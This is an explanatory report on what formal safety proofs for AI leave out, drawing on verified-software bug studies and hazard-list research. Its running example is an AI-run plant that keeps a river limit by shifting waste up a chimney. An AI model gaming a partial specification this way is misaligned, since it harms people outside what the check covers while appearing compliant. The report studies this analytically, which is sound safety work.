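# Hazards that AI safety proofs leave out

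## What does a safety proof cover, and what does it leave out?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as a written description requires. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, at first with toy programs and later with compilers, operating systems and flight controllers. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, including ones nobody would have thought to try. Some AI researchers want to use formal verification on AI systems too, so that a developer could show, before switching a system on, that it will stay within set limits. But a system can stay within every limit and still do harm if the people who wrote the limits left something out.

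To prove anything about a system's effects, engineers need a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A specification defines what has to happen but not how. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of a milk round, where the specification is one delivery to each store by the shortest total route, and the program is the list of turns for the driver. A *verifier*, usually another program, then checks whether the system meets the specification in every course of events the world model allows. If the check fails, the verifier can often return a counterexample, a course of events in which the system breaks the specification.

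A valid proof shows that the specification holds if the world is as the model describes it. Smith, a computer scientist writing for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, thought "correctness" much too grand a word for this. The proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with each other, and Smith wanted the field to call this "relative consistency" instead.

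To see the limits of such a proof, suppose an AI runs a chemical plant that has to dispose of 10 units of waste a day. The operators worry about the river beside the plant, so they require that at most 1 unit of waste enter it on any day. They build a world model of the plant, and the verifier proves that r ≤ 1 on every day of every history the model allows, where r is the amount of waste that enters the river that day.

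The theorem does not include a, the amount of waste that goes into the air. A day with 1 unit in the river and 9 up the chimney satisfies the specification, and so does a day with none in the river and all 10 up the chimney. The theorem remains true even if the waste in the air makes people in the town downwind ill.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, sets out the fullest plan for using proofs of this kind on advanced AI. *Guaranteed safe AI* refers to a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be an outright proof, an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation.

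In their notation, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses the next action based on the history of observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution so that the modeller can leave unknowns open. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. For the plant, ψ could be the probability that the river limit holds on every day of the year. Air pollution affects that number only if somebody includes it in the specification.

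Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". This is sensible, since nobody can model everything, but it means that a gap in the specification can cause a gap in the model. If the operators care only about the river, their model needs pumps, pipes and water, and it can leave out the wind and the town. The verifier would then never produce a counterexample that involves smoke, because the model doesn't include smoke.

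How much a specification leaves out depends on how ambitious its writers were. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options on a ladder, ordered by how much safety each would give if someone managed to implement it:

- Level 0: no specification at all.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges rates the system's safety by intuition.
- Level 2: a specification in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets.
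- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications of limited safety properties, the ones that are fairly easy to formalise.
- Level 4: a specification in logic that relies on neural networks to tie certain human concepts to physical states.
- Level 5: a specification that AI puts together from parts, all of which humans audit.
- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties, which take a lot of work to express.
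- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts.

The ladder mixes two scales. Some rungs differ in how people express the specification (judges, plain language, logic with neural parts), while Levels 3, 6 and 7 differ in how much it covers. Coverage is the scale that matters for unmentioned harms. The plant's river limit belongs at Level 3 because it is a *partial specification*, which covers one kind of harm and omits the rest. Level 7 omits nothing by definition, but only on the assumption that someone has already written down everything people might want.

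Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with the easy cases, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can plausibly build a machine that refuses a fixed list of sequences, but the proof offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. People would prefer a proof that whatever comes out of the machine is safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, said that such a proof is about a thousand years of progress in microbiology away. The figure is rhetorical, but the property that engineers can state is narrower than the one they want, and the proof leaves out the harms that only the broader property would cover.

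Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally that the three-part architecture shifts the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this sort of worry by noting that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right for assumptions that somebody wrote down, but it is a weaker answer for a property missing from the specification. Even then, an explicit specification helps a little, because an outsider can read "at most 1 unit in the river" and ask about the air.

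The question has become more practical since 2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme of this kind, and *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out its revised plan. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme concentrates instead on tools that let fleets of AI agents produce proofs in bulk, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann expects that as this scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will need to audit carefully.

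### Four ways harm can follow a valid proof

People can get hurt even if the proof about the plant is valid. This can happen in four ways, which are easy for an outside observer to confuse. Smith's paper includes an example of each, though it doesn't group them this way.

**A property is missing.** The operators specified nothing about the air, the AI burns 9 units a day, and the town breathes the smoke. Smith gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer specifies an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power limit, a cost and a volume, but doesn't think to rule out a machine that flings projectiles when the door opens. Smith held that no buyer could list everything, because contracts between people rely on common sense to cover what they omit, and that the computer programs of the time had no common sense. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. An *unlisted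 hazard*, such as the smoke, is one that can occur while every property in the specification holds.

**A property is written wrongly.** Somebody thought of the right requirement but did not state it correctly. The operators meant to limit the total to 1 unit a day but wrote 1 unit a day for each of the plant's four pipes. Smith gives the example of a program that should split a number C into two factors. The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version could return −1 and −14.

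**The world model is false.** The limit is the one the operators intended, but their model leaves out groundwater, and waste seeps from a storage pond into the river. The river receives 3 units, so the system has broken its specification in reality, even though it never could within the model. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of the software would have revealed the problem, because any such proof would have relied on a model that left out the moon.

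Engineers can partly guard against a false model by using a *sound over-approximation*, which allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If nobody knows how fast the pond leaks, the model can allow any rate up to some safe maximum. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to adjust a guarantee for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is one in a million, the river limit holds for a year with probability of at least about 99.96%. That figure covers only the river limit and does not account for any hazard from the chimney.

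**The trusted computing base fails.** This is the software and hardware that a proof assumes to be correct and does not check. The valve controller's processor might have a defect. Smith mentions another American warning system in which a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a machine's memory and devices) with machine-checked proofs. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what is assumed to be correct, including the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The seL4 developers have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out.

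The same project shows how easily people could mistake one of these failures for another. Its developers proved that secrets do not leak from one program to another, but they state that this holds only for the channels in their model, which leaves out timing. The specification already contains the right property, so the remedy is to add timing to the model without changing the specification. But to someone who loses a password through a timing leak, it will look as if the proof left out the relevant harm.

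A workable test is to compare the world with the specification as written. If the gauge in the river reads more than 1, the specification has been violated, and investigators should look at the world model and the trusted computing base. If the gauge reads less than 1 and people are still ill, the problem is in the specification, and investigators should ask whether anyone had tried to write down this harm. If someone had, they can correct what was written, but a missing property is harder to deal with because there is no text to correct. The seL4 developers can call their list of assumptions exhaustive because they know how they built the proof. About missing properties, they note only that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proofs so far do not capture, and it's hard to see how they could have listed those expectations.

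### Splitting the risk in two

A little probability shows what a partial specification does to the total risk. Over any period, say a year, either the system breaks its specification at some point or it doesn't. Harm has to fall on one side or the other, so

P(harm) = P(harm and specification violated) + P(harm and specification satisfied).

A proof works on the first term. That term can't be larger than the probability of a violation, so a verifier that pushes the probability of a violation down pushes the first term down with it. The proof puts no limit on the second term. The smoke belongs there, along with every other unlisted hazard. (So does harm from a wrongly written property, since the system satisfies the specification as it stands. To keep things simple, suppose the operators wrote the river limit correctly.)

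Here are some invented numbers for the plant.

| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, river limit broken | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm, river limit kept | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Total probability of harm | 0.015 | 0.005001 |

The proof has made the harm it addresses ten thousand times less likely, but harm as a whole only about three times less likely. A press release would presumably use the first figure, which could mislead readers about the overall reduction.

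A better proof would barely change this result. A perfect proof, which would reduce the first term to zero, would cut total risk by a factor of exactly 3. In general, a proof can cut total risk by at most a factor of 1 + (first term ÷ second term), using the values of both terms before the proof. How much a proof helps therefore depends on the second term, which the proof doesn't measure. If the second term had been 1 in 10,000, the same proof would have cut total risk a hundredfold. After the proof, 99.98% of the remaining risk at the plant comes from hazards left out of the specification, compared with a third beforehand, so an operator with money left over should spend it on the chimney.

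*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a closely related formula for the risk of rare catastrophes. It divides the risk according to whether the argument behind an estimate is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

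That is a reason to distrust the table's figure of one in a million, since the chance of a serious mistake in the world model could easily be larger. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because if the first term fell only to 1 in 10,000, total risk would still fall by a factor of about 2.9. The more important difference is that Ord and colleagues are concerned with arguments that fail, whereas the plant's proof can be sound in every respect, with a true world model and working hardware, and still leave the second term at 1 in 200. The mistake is to infer from "the river is safe" that "the plant is safe", a further step that nobody has proved.

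The table also favors the proof by holding the second term fixed. The plant still has to dispose of 10 units every day, and a firm limit on the river gives the AI a reason to send more of them up the chimney. If that raises the second term from 1 in 200 to more than about 3 in 200, the plant is more dangerous with the proof than without it.

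## What has gone wrong in software that was proved correct?

The chemical plant is an imaginary example, but engineers have proved a good deal of real software correct, and other people have searched it for faults. Their results give some idea of where faults remain after a proof has ruled out the ordinary ones. None of this software is an AI system, and most of it does a job that can be described in one sentence, such as unpacking a file or translating a program.

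### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Distributed systems like these keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one server fails. They are hard to program because messages between the servers can arrive late, twice or not at all.

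IronFleet's and Verdi's developers set out to prove linearizability, which means that the group of servers looks to its clients like one server handling one request at a time. Chapar's developers set out to prove a weaker property, causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. For example, if someone uploads a photo and then posts a comment announcing it, nobody should see the comment without the photo.

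Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and ran the systems under a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and interrupted writes to disk. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other, and found none, but they did find 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
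|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, saved a snapshot of the data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The shim, tools and specification, where these bugs occurred, typically come to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs assume to be correct.

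The algorithm behind Chapar's proof assumed reliable delivery, but the servers sent their updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. An old update that arrived a second time could overwrite newer data, and a client could then see an effect without its cause. The developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model describes. This is therefore a case of a false world model.

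The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which could report that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool processed only the first message in the output, which listed no errors, and missed the second, which reported the crash. It then built the program as usual. The trusted computing base had failed, although the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs was fine.

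Classified by cause, 14 of the 16 bugs were in the trusted computing base, which includes the shim layer and the tools. The river gauge test, which compares the world with the specification as written, classifies some of them differently. Fonseca and colleagues found that six of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang without returning wrong results. Neither Verdi's developers nor Chapar's had tried to prove that the servers would keep answering. A crashed server satisfies a specification that only forbids wrong answers, but the crash is an unlisted hazard for anyone who depends on the service.

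One of those six crashes happened in code generated from verified source. When a server that had been offline was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

IronFleet's developers did set out to prove that their servers keep responding, and IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs. It also had the least unverified code of the three systems, so it's hard to tell whether aiming for that proof or having less unverified code helped.

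The specification bugs are few, but they are more relevant to this report. One was a wrongly written property in a sample program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that the photo was there once the comment said "Uploaded". Instead, it checked again that the comment was there, which was bound to be true.

The other was a property missing from IronFleet's specification. Clients send a request again if they get no reply, so a server has to recognise repeats, or it might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the function off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single request to increase it.

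IronFleet's developers said they had known about this. They understood linearizability not to include handling each request exactly once, and said the application on top could remove duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally rely on exactly-once handling. The two groups disagreed about whether the property was missing, but neither disputed what the proof covered.

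Fonseca and colleagues then automated the trick. Their tool disables pieces of code at random and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the disabled code does something that the specification doesn't require. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool rediscovered the gap after an average of 18 attempts for one, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. But the method relies on the programmers having thought of the property when they wrote the code. If IronFleet's programmers hadn't considered repeated requests, there would have been no code for handling them that the tool could disable.

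For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 known bugs, reported over one year, in four unverified distributed systems built for real use. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because those systems have many more features and users than the prototypes, but they offer a reason for the difference in protocol bugs. A coding mistake survives in a verified component only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, while in the shim layer one mistake is enough to cause a bug.

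### Testing a compiler and a file compressor

The researchers in that comparison searched the verified systems by hand but relied on users' reports for the others, which is an obvious weakness. An earlier paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), put verified and unverified software through the same test. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated every program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If one compiler's translation gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

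"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported over three years. Every compiler tested, including several that engineers use for safety-critical equipment, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. In GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end, the stage that rearranges a program to make it run faster.

CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The proof did not yet cover the front end, the stage that first processes the program's text, and the researchers found six wrong translations there. They found two more faults that came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. This description was a slightly false world model because it omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so the compiler could put too large a number there. The error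 did no damage because the next program in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

The testers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end after about six CPU-years of trying. This is probably the best evidence that a proof does what it should, because the same test had found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front-end code where the bugs had been.

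Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, later ran two batches of a million random programs through newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong translation. CompCert's developer said Csmith had still been a great help because it exposed cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Like Verdi's crashes, these failures did not contradict the proof, because a compiler that stops has not mistranslated anything.

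The same pattern appeared in 2026 in software that AI agents wrote. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs, which a small program checks. Ten agents used it to build lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib, and prove it correct. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, described the result in *Lean* (2026): "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

One of the main theorems is a round trip. For any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression setting, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original. In symbols, with C for the compressor, D for the decompressor and ℓ for the setting,

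D(C(x, ℓ)) = x for every x shorter than 2³⁰ bytes.

This is a strong guarantee about an endless variety of inputs, but it doesn't cover everything one would want from a compressor. Two functions that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy it, though Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format that rule out such trivial solutions. The round-trip guarantee also doesn't specify what D does with data that C didn't produce, which is what an attacker would send.

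*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a test in April that looked for such inputs. The blogger gave the code to an AI agent, a version of Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of malformed input, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files itself, modelled on attacks that had worked against the original zlib.

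After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code. It had found two bugs elsewhere.

The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had written any theorems about. A ZIP file's header states the size of its contents. Lean-zip tried to set aside that much memory without comparing the number with the actual size of the file, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard unzip tool checks the number and doesn't crash. This is a missing property, because the bug doesn't make any theorem about lean-zip false, and nobody had required the program to survive a header with a false size.

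The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime calculated that it needed n + 24 bytes of memory. It held this sum in 64 bits, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserved only 23 bytes but let the program write far more, which can corrupt neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault, and the runtime is part of the trusted computing base of every Lean proof. Lean (2026) fixed the fault in a release on 14 April and added checks against similar overflows.

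The 105 million runs are good evidence that lean-zip is robust, but weaker evidence for the value of its round-trip theorem. Fuzzers of this kind are best at finding crashes and memory faults, and Lean already prevents most memory faults, whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The archive code had no theorems, and even there the fault was a failed request for memory, with no corruption. The CompCert tests are stronger evidence for the value of proof, because Yang and colleagues were looking for wrong results, which CompCert's proof rules out.

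### Wrong specifications in libcrux

Lean-zip's theorems were at least checked by machine. ("Were checked" is the point at issue in a bitter dispute between two security firms.)

Cryspen publishes libcrux, a cryptographic library written largely in the Rust language. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, which competes with Cryspen for security work, accused the company of overselling its proofs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and contrasted them with marketing that promised "the highest level of assurance".

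Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that verification had never meant an absence of bugs, that much of libcrux was still unverified, and that the bugs under discussion were in unverified parts. The reply also describes the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. HACL* has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified stubs, which connect the library to different platforms. In nine years the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More commonly, users found bugs in the stubs, which make up little more than 1% of the code.

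Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software responded with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reports three. All concern ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to work out.

The first error is a wrong constant in the specification. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand y, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the fraction, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 (rounded down) and the right constant for shrinking. With d = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832, where the standard gives 0.

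The specification is wrong because its formula disagrees with the standard's on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, and on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs for d = 11. Symbolic Software writes that the two disagree on every input for d = 11 as well, but they agree on the other 1,408, including 0.

The second finding is a missing conversion in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM does some of its calculations on a transformed version of the data, and it has to convert the result back before adding it to untransformed data. Leaving out that step is a bit like adding a sound's frequency spectrum to its waveform. The third is a false lemma (an intermediate claim in a proof) that certain values fit into one bit. They are 12-bit values, which can range from 0 to 4095.

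In both cases, the specification was wrong but the code that runs was right, so no users were harmed. Oddly, the errors lasted, even though a proof that correct code matches an incorrect specification should fail. According to Symbolic Software, nobody had run the relevant proofs. Cryspen's build system made the proof checker accept certain modules without checking them, including a group of slow ones skipped by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that turned the slow checks on. Cryspen's status page still listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

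The code computes the right function, so an honest attempt to finish proving it against the wrong definition would have failed, and somebody would have had to find out why. Symbolic Software therefore seems mistaken when it also argues that finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against that definition. These modules had no valid proof, so part of this case lies outside the four ways that harm can follow a valid proof.

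Bhargavan's reply addresses the post of 5 February but not the three later findings. It states that Cryspen reruns its verification automatically and that every code change must pass. Both accounts could be true if the automatic run counts a skipped module as a pass.

Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells security services and advertises them at the end of its post. But the findings cite specific lines of public code, which anyone can compare with the published standard. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, a preprint from the same firm, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's libraries. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four are in specifications and proofs. The two sides therefore agree on where most of the bugs are, but disagree about whether a specification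 counts as part of the "verified code". For a user it probably should, because a proof is worth little without it. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon, though Amazon documented the limits of its proofs more clearly and ran the proofs more consistently.

### A Wi-Fi flaw that left the proofs true

The clearest example of a missing property comes from Wi-Fi. In 2017, nearly every modern protected network used a protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that provides the signal. This four-way handshake confirms that both devices have the password and produces a fresh key for encrypting what they send each other.

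Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is who it claims to be. Others had proved the encryption secure. Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then published a flaw in how the phone installs the key. The phone installs it when the third message arrives. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point may send the third message again, and the phone would then install the same key a second time. Installing a key also resets the counter that numbers the phone's packets, so the numbers repeat. The encryption is safe only if no number occurs twice with the same key. When one does, someone who can guess the contents of one packet can decrypt another with the same number. An attacker within radio range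 could deliberately make the phone reinstall the key.

During such an attack, the key remains secret, and the attacker cannot impersonate the phone or the access point. Everything the researchers had proved about the handshake is still true while the attacker reads the traffic. Their models did not describe when a device installs the key, so they could not have proved or refuted that it installs each key only once. The proof about the encryption didn't help either, because nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together.

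*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a response by the verification company Galois, defends the original proofs on the grounds that they never covered the behaviour in question. Galois regards that omission as a deliberate choice of scope. This is fair to the researchers, but less comforting for the people using the network, who wanted their messages to stay private and cared about the key only as a means to that.

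Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading the Wi-Fi code of OpenBSD, an operating system, to check a claim for another paper. One line installed the key, and Vanhoef wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Once Vanhoef had asked that question, researchers could study it with formal methods. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, contains the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. The model also supports an argument that the patched protocol is secure. It had to include the handshake, the encryption, a sleep mode and their interactions, drawn from a standard of more than three thousand pages.

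### Why general AI is a harder case

The proofs in these cases largely held where they applied. The faults were mostly in connecting code, in tools, and in specifications that were wrong or incomplete. But bug counts probably understate how often specifications leave out a needed property. A tester recognises a crash or a wrong result at once, but someone has to expect a property to notice that it is missing. Fonseca's team and IronFleet's developers read the same specification and could not agree on whether it left anything out.

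Reviewers of ordinary software also have something to check a specification against. Symbolic Software could compare Cryspen's formula with the published standard and see that one constant was different. Yang and colleagues could run the same program through several compilers because everybody agrees on what a C program should do. No comparable document sets out what a general-purpose AI may do to the people around it, and a difference between two such systems' responses to a request doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

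Hazards are also harder to list for a system that can do more. A decompressor only turns bytes into other bytes, so its developers can go through most of the ways it might cause trouble. Even so, lean-zip's developers overlooked the possibility that a header could contain a false number. An AI system that can send messages, spend money and write programs can do damage in far more ways, many of them through other people.

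Ammann's expectation that trust will concentrate in the specifications already has some support. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for the output of other programs. Every specification went through human and independent review, and the reviewers found defects, including some in the published standards. The paper concludes that the adequacy of a specification "cannot be proved". Those checkers had to decide questions with exact answers, such as whether another program's proof is valid. Reviewers of a specification for general AI would have to judge its adequacy without such exact answers to guide them.

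## How many hazards do expert lists miss?

Engineers who design chemical plants and military equipment routinely list hazards, and a few have measured how much the lists leave out. Their results matter for proofs because a safety specification often starts as a list like this. Someone names the things that could go wrong, and someone else writes a property to rule out each one, so no property covers a hazard that isn't on the list.

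### How engineers make the lists

In the chemical and oil industries the usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which grew out of work at the chemical company ICI in 1963, as Haugen and Rausand note in *Risk Assessment*. A team of engineers and operators sits down with a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments, divides it into sections and takes each section through the same steps:

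1. State what the section should do.
2. Combine that intention with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to get a deviation, such as "no flow".
3. Think of everything that could cause the deviation.
4. Work out what would happen next.
5. Check which safeguards are in place, and recommend more if they look too weak.
6. Repeat with the next guide word.

Suppose a team does this for the chemical plant in the opening example, starting with the pipe that takes waste to the river. "More flow" leads them to a valve that sticks open, and "reverse flow" to a flood that pushes river water back up the pipe. The consultancy Primatech defines the guide word "as well as" as a case where everything intended happens along with something else, which might make someone ask what else is in the waste. "No flow" could lead them to the chimney if somebody asks where the waste goes when the pipe is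 blocked, but a team that stops at "the tank fills up" would miss it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts instead. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and traces what each failure would do to the rest of the system. As Pasman and Rogers explain in *HAZOP*, engineers rely mainly on HAZOP to find dangerous chains of events and add FMEA to assess how reliable the equipment is. At the imaginary plant, an analyst could cover every valve and pump in an FMEA without listing the smoke, because a furnace that burns 9 units of waste a day hasn't failed.

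HAZOP's set of deviations is close to complete, since a flow can differ from the designers' intention in only a limited number of ways. But Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, point out that a team can consider the right deviation and still miss a cause or a consequence. The same scenario also tends to come up under several guide words, which gives the team a second chance to notice it but makes the meetings tedious. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that a large majority had made their own changes to the industry's guidelines. Some studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately and others did not, although these operations are likely to be more dangerous than normal running.

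### Two lists for the same equipment

We may be able to estimate how much a list misses without having a complete list, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and fish again. If half the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

Two teams that list hazards for the same system can do the same sum. Let N₁ and N₂ be the lengths of their lists and N₁₂ the number of hazards on both. The share of the second list that the first team also found, N₁₂ / N₂, serves as an estimate of the share of all hazards that the first team found, N₁ / N. Rearranging gives

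N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes a comparison of hazard lists from two contractors competing to supply Britain's Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to listing hazards. Independent safety auditors compared the lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

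| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-point | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Mid-point, without optional extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

At the midpoint, the estimate was 46 × 40 / 22 = 83.6 hazards. The two contractors had found 64 between them, so about 20 were on neither list, and each contractor had found about half of the total.

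Some of those hazards belonged to enhancements that the customer considered and later dropped. One of these was on Contractor 1's list and seven were on Contractor 2's, with none on both, so the formula doesn't work for the enhancements alone because it would mean dividing by zero. Without the enhancements, the estimated total falls to 67.5 hazards, of which the contractors found 56, so 11 or 12 are still missing.

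By the end of the phase, the contractors had found 46 hazards between them, and the estimated total was 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, which implies that they had missed less than one. Each contractor had found more than 85% of the estimated total. Caseley and colleagues think it may be reasonable to expect to find about 85% early in a project, though they based this on only one case and some earlier work.

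The improvement is encouraging, but matching takes judgement, and a different auditor did it the second time without seeing the earlier results. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". These look like the same hazard, but the second wording could also cover an enemy hearing the equipment. Contractor 1 also listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, where Contractor 2 listed only "Human error". An auditor could reasonably count that as one match or three. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7 hazards against 51 found, leaving nearly four missing.

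Some of the hazards that only one contractor listed were quite ordinary, such as excessive vibration (Contractor 1) and inadequate ventilation (Contractor 2). The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards that both listed, but for two of the others, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the differences, such as one design using more toxic materials than the other.

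### Hazards that both teams overlook

The formula works only if every hazard is equally easy to find, but some real hazards are harder to find than others. An invented example illustrates the resulting error. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 obscure ones.

Each team will find about 50 hazards, 45 obvious and 5 obscure. About 41 will be on both lists, because both teams find an obvious hazard 81% of the time and an obscure one 1% of the time. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The teams have found 59 between them, so they conclude that they have missed only two hazards, rather than 41.

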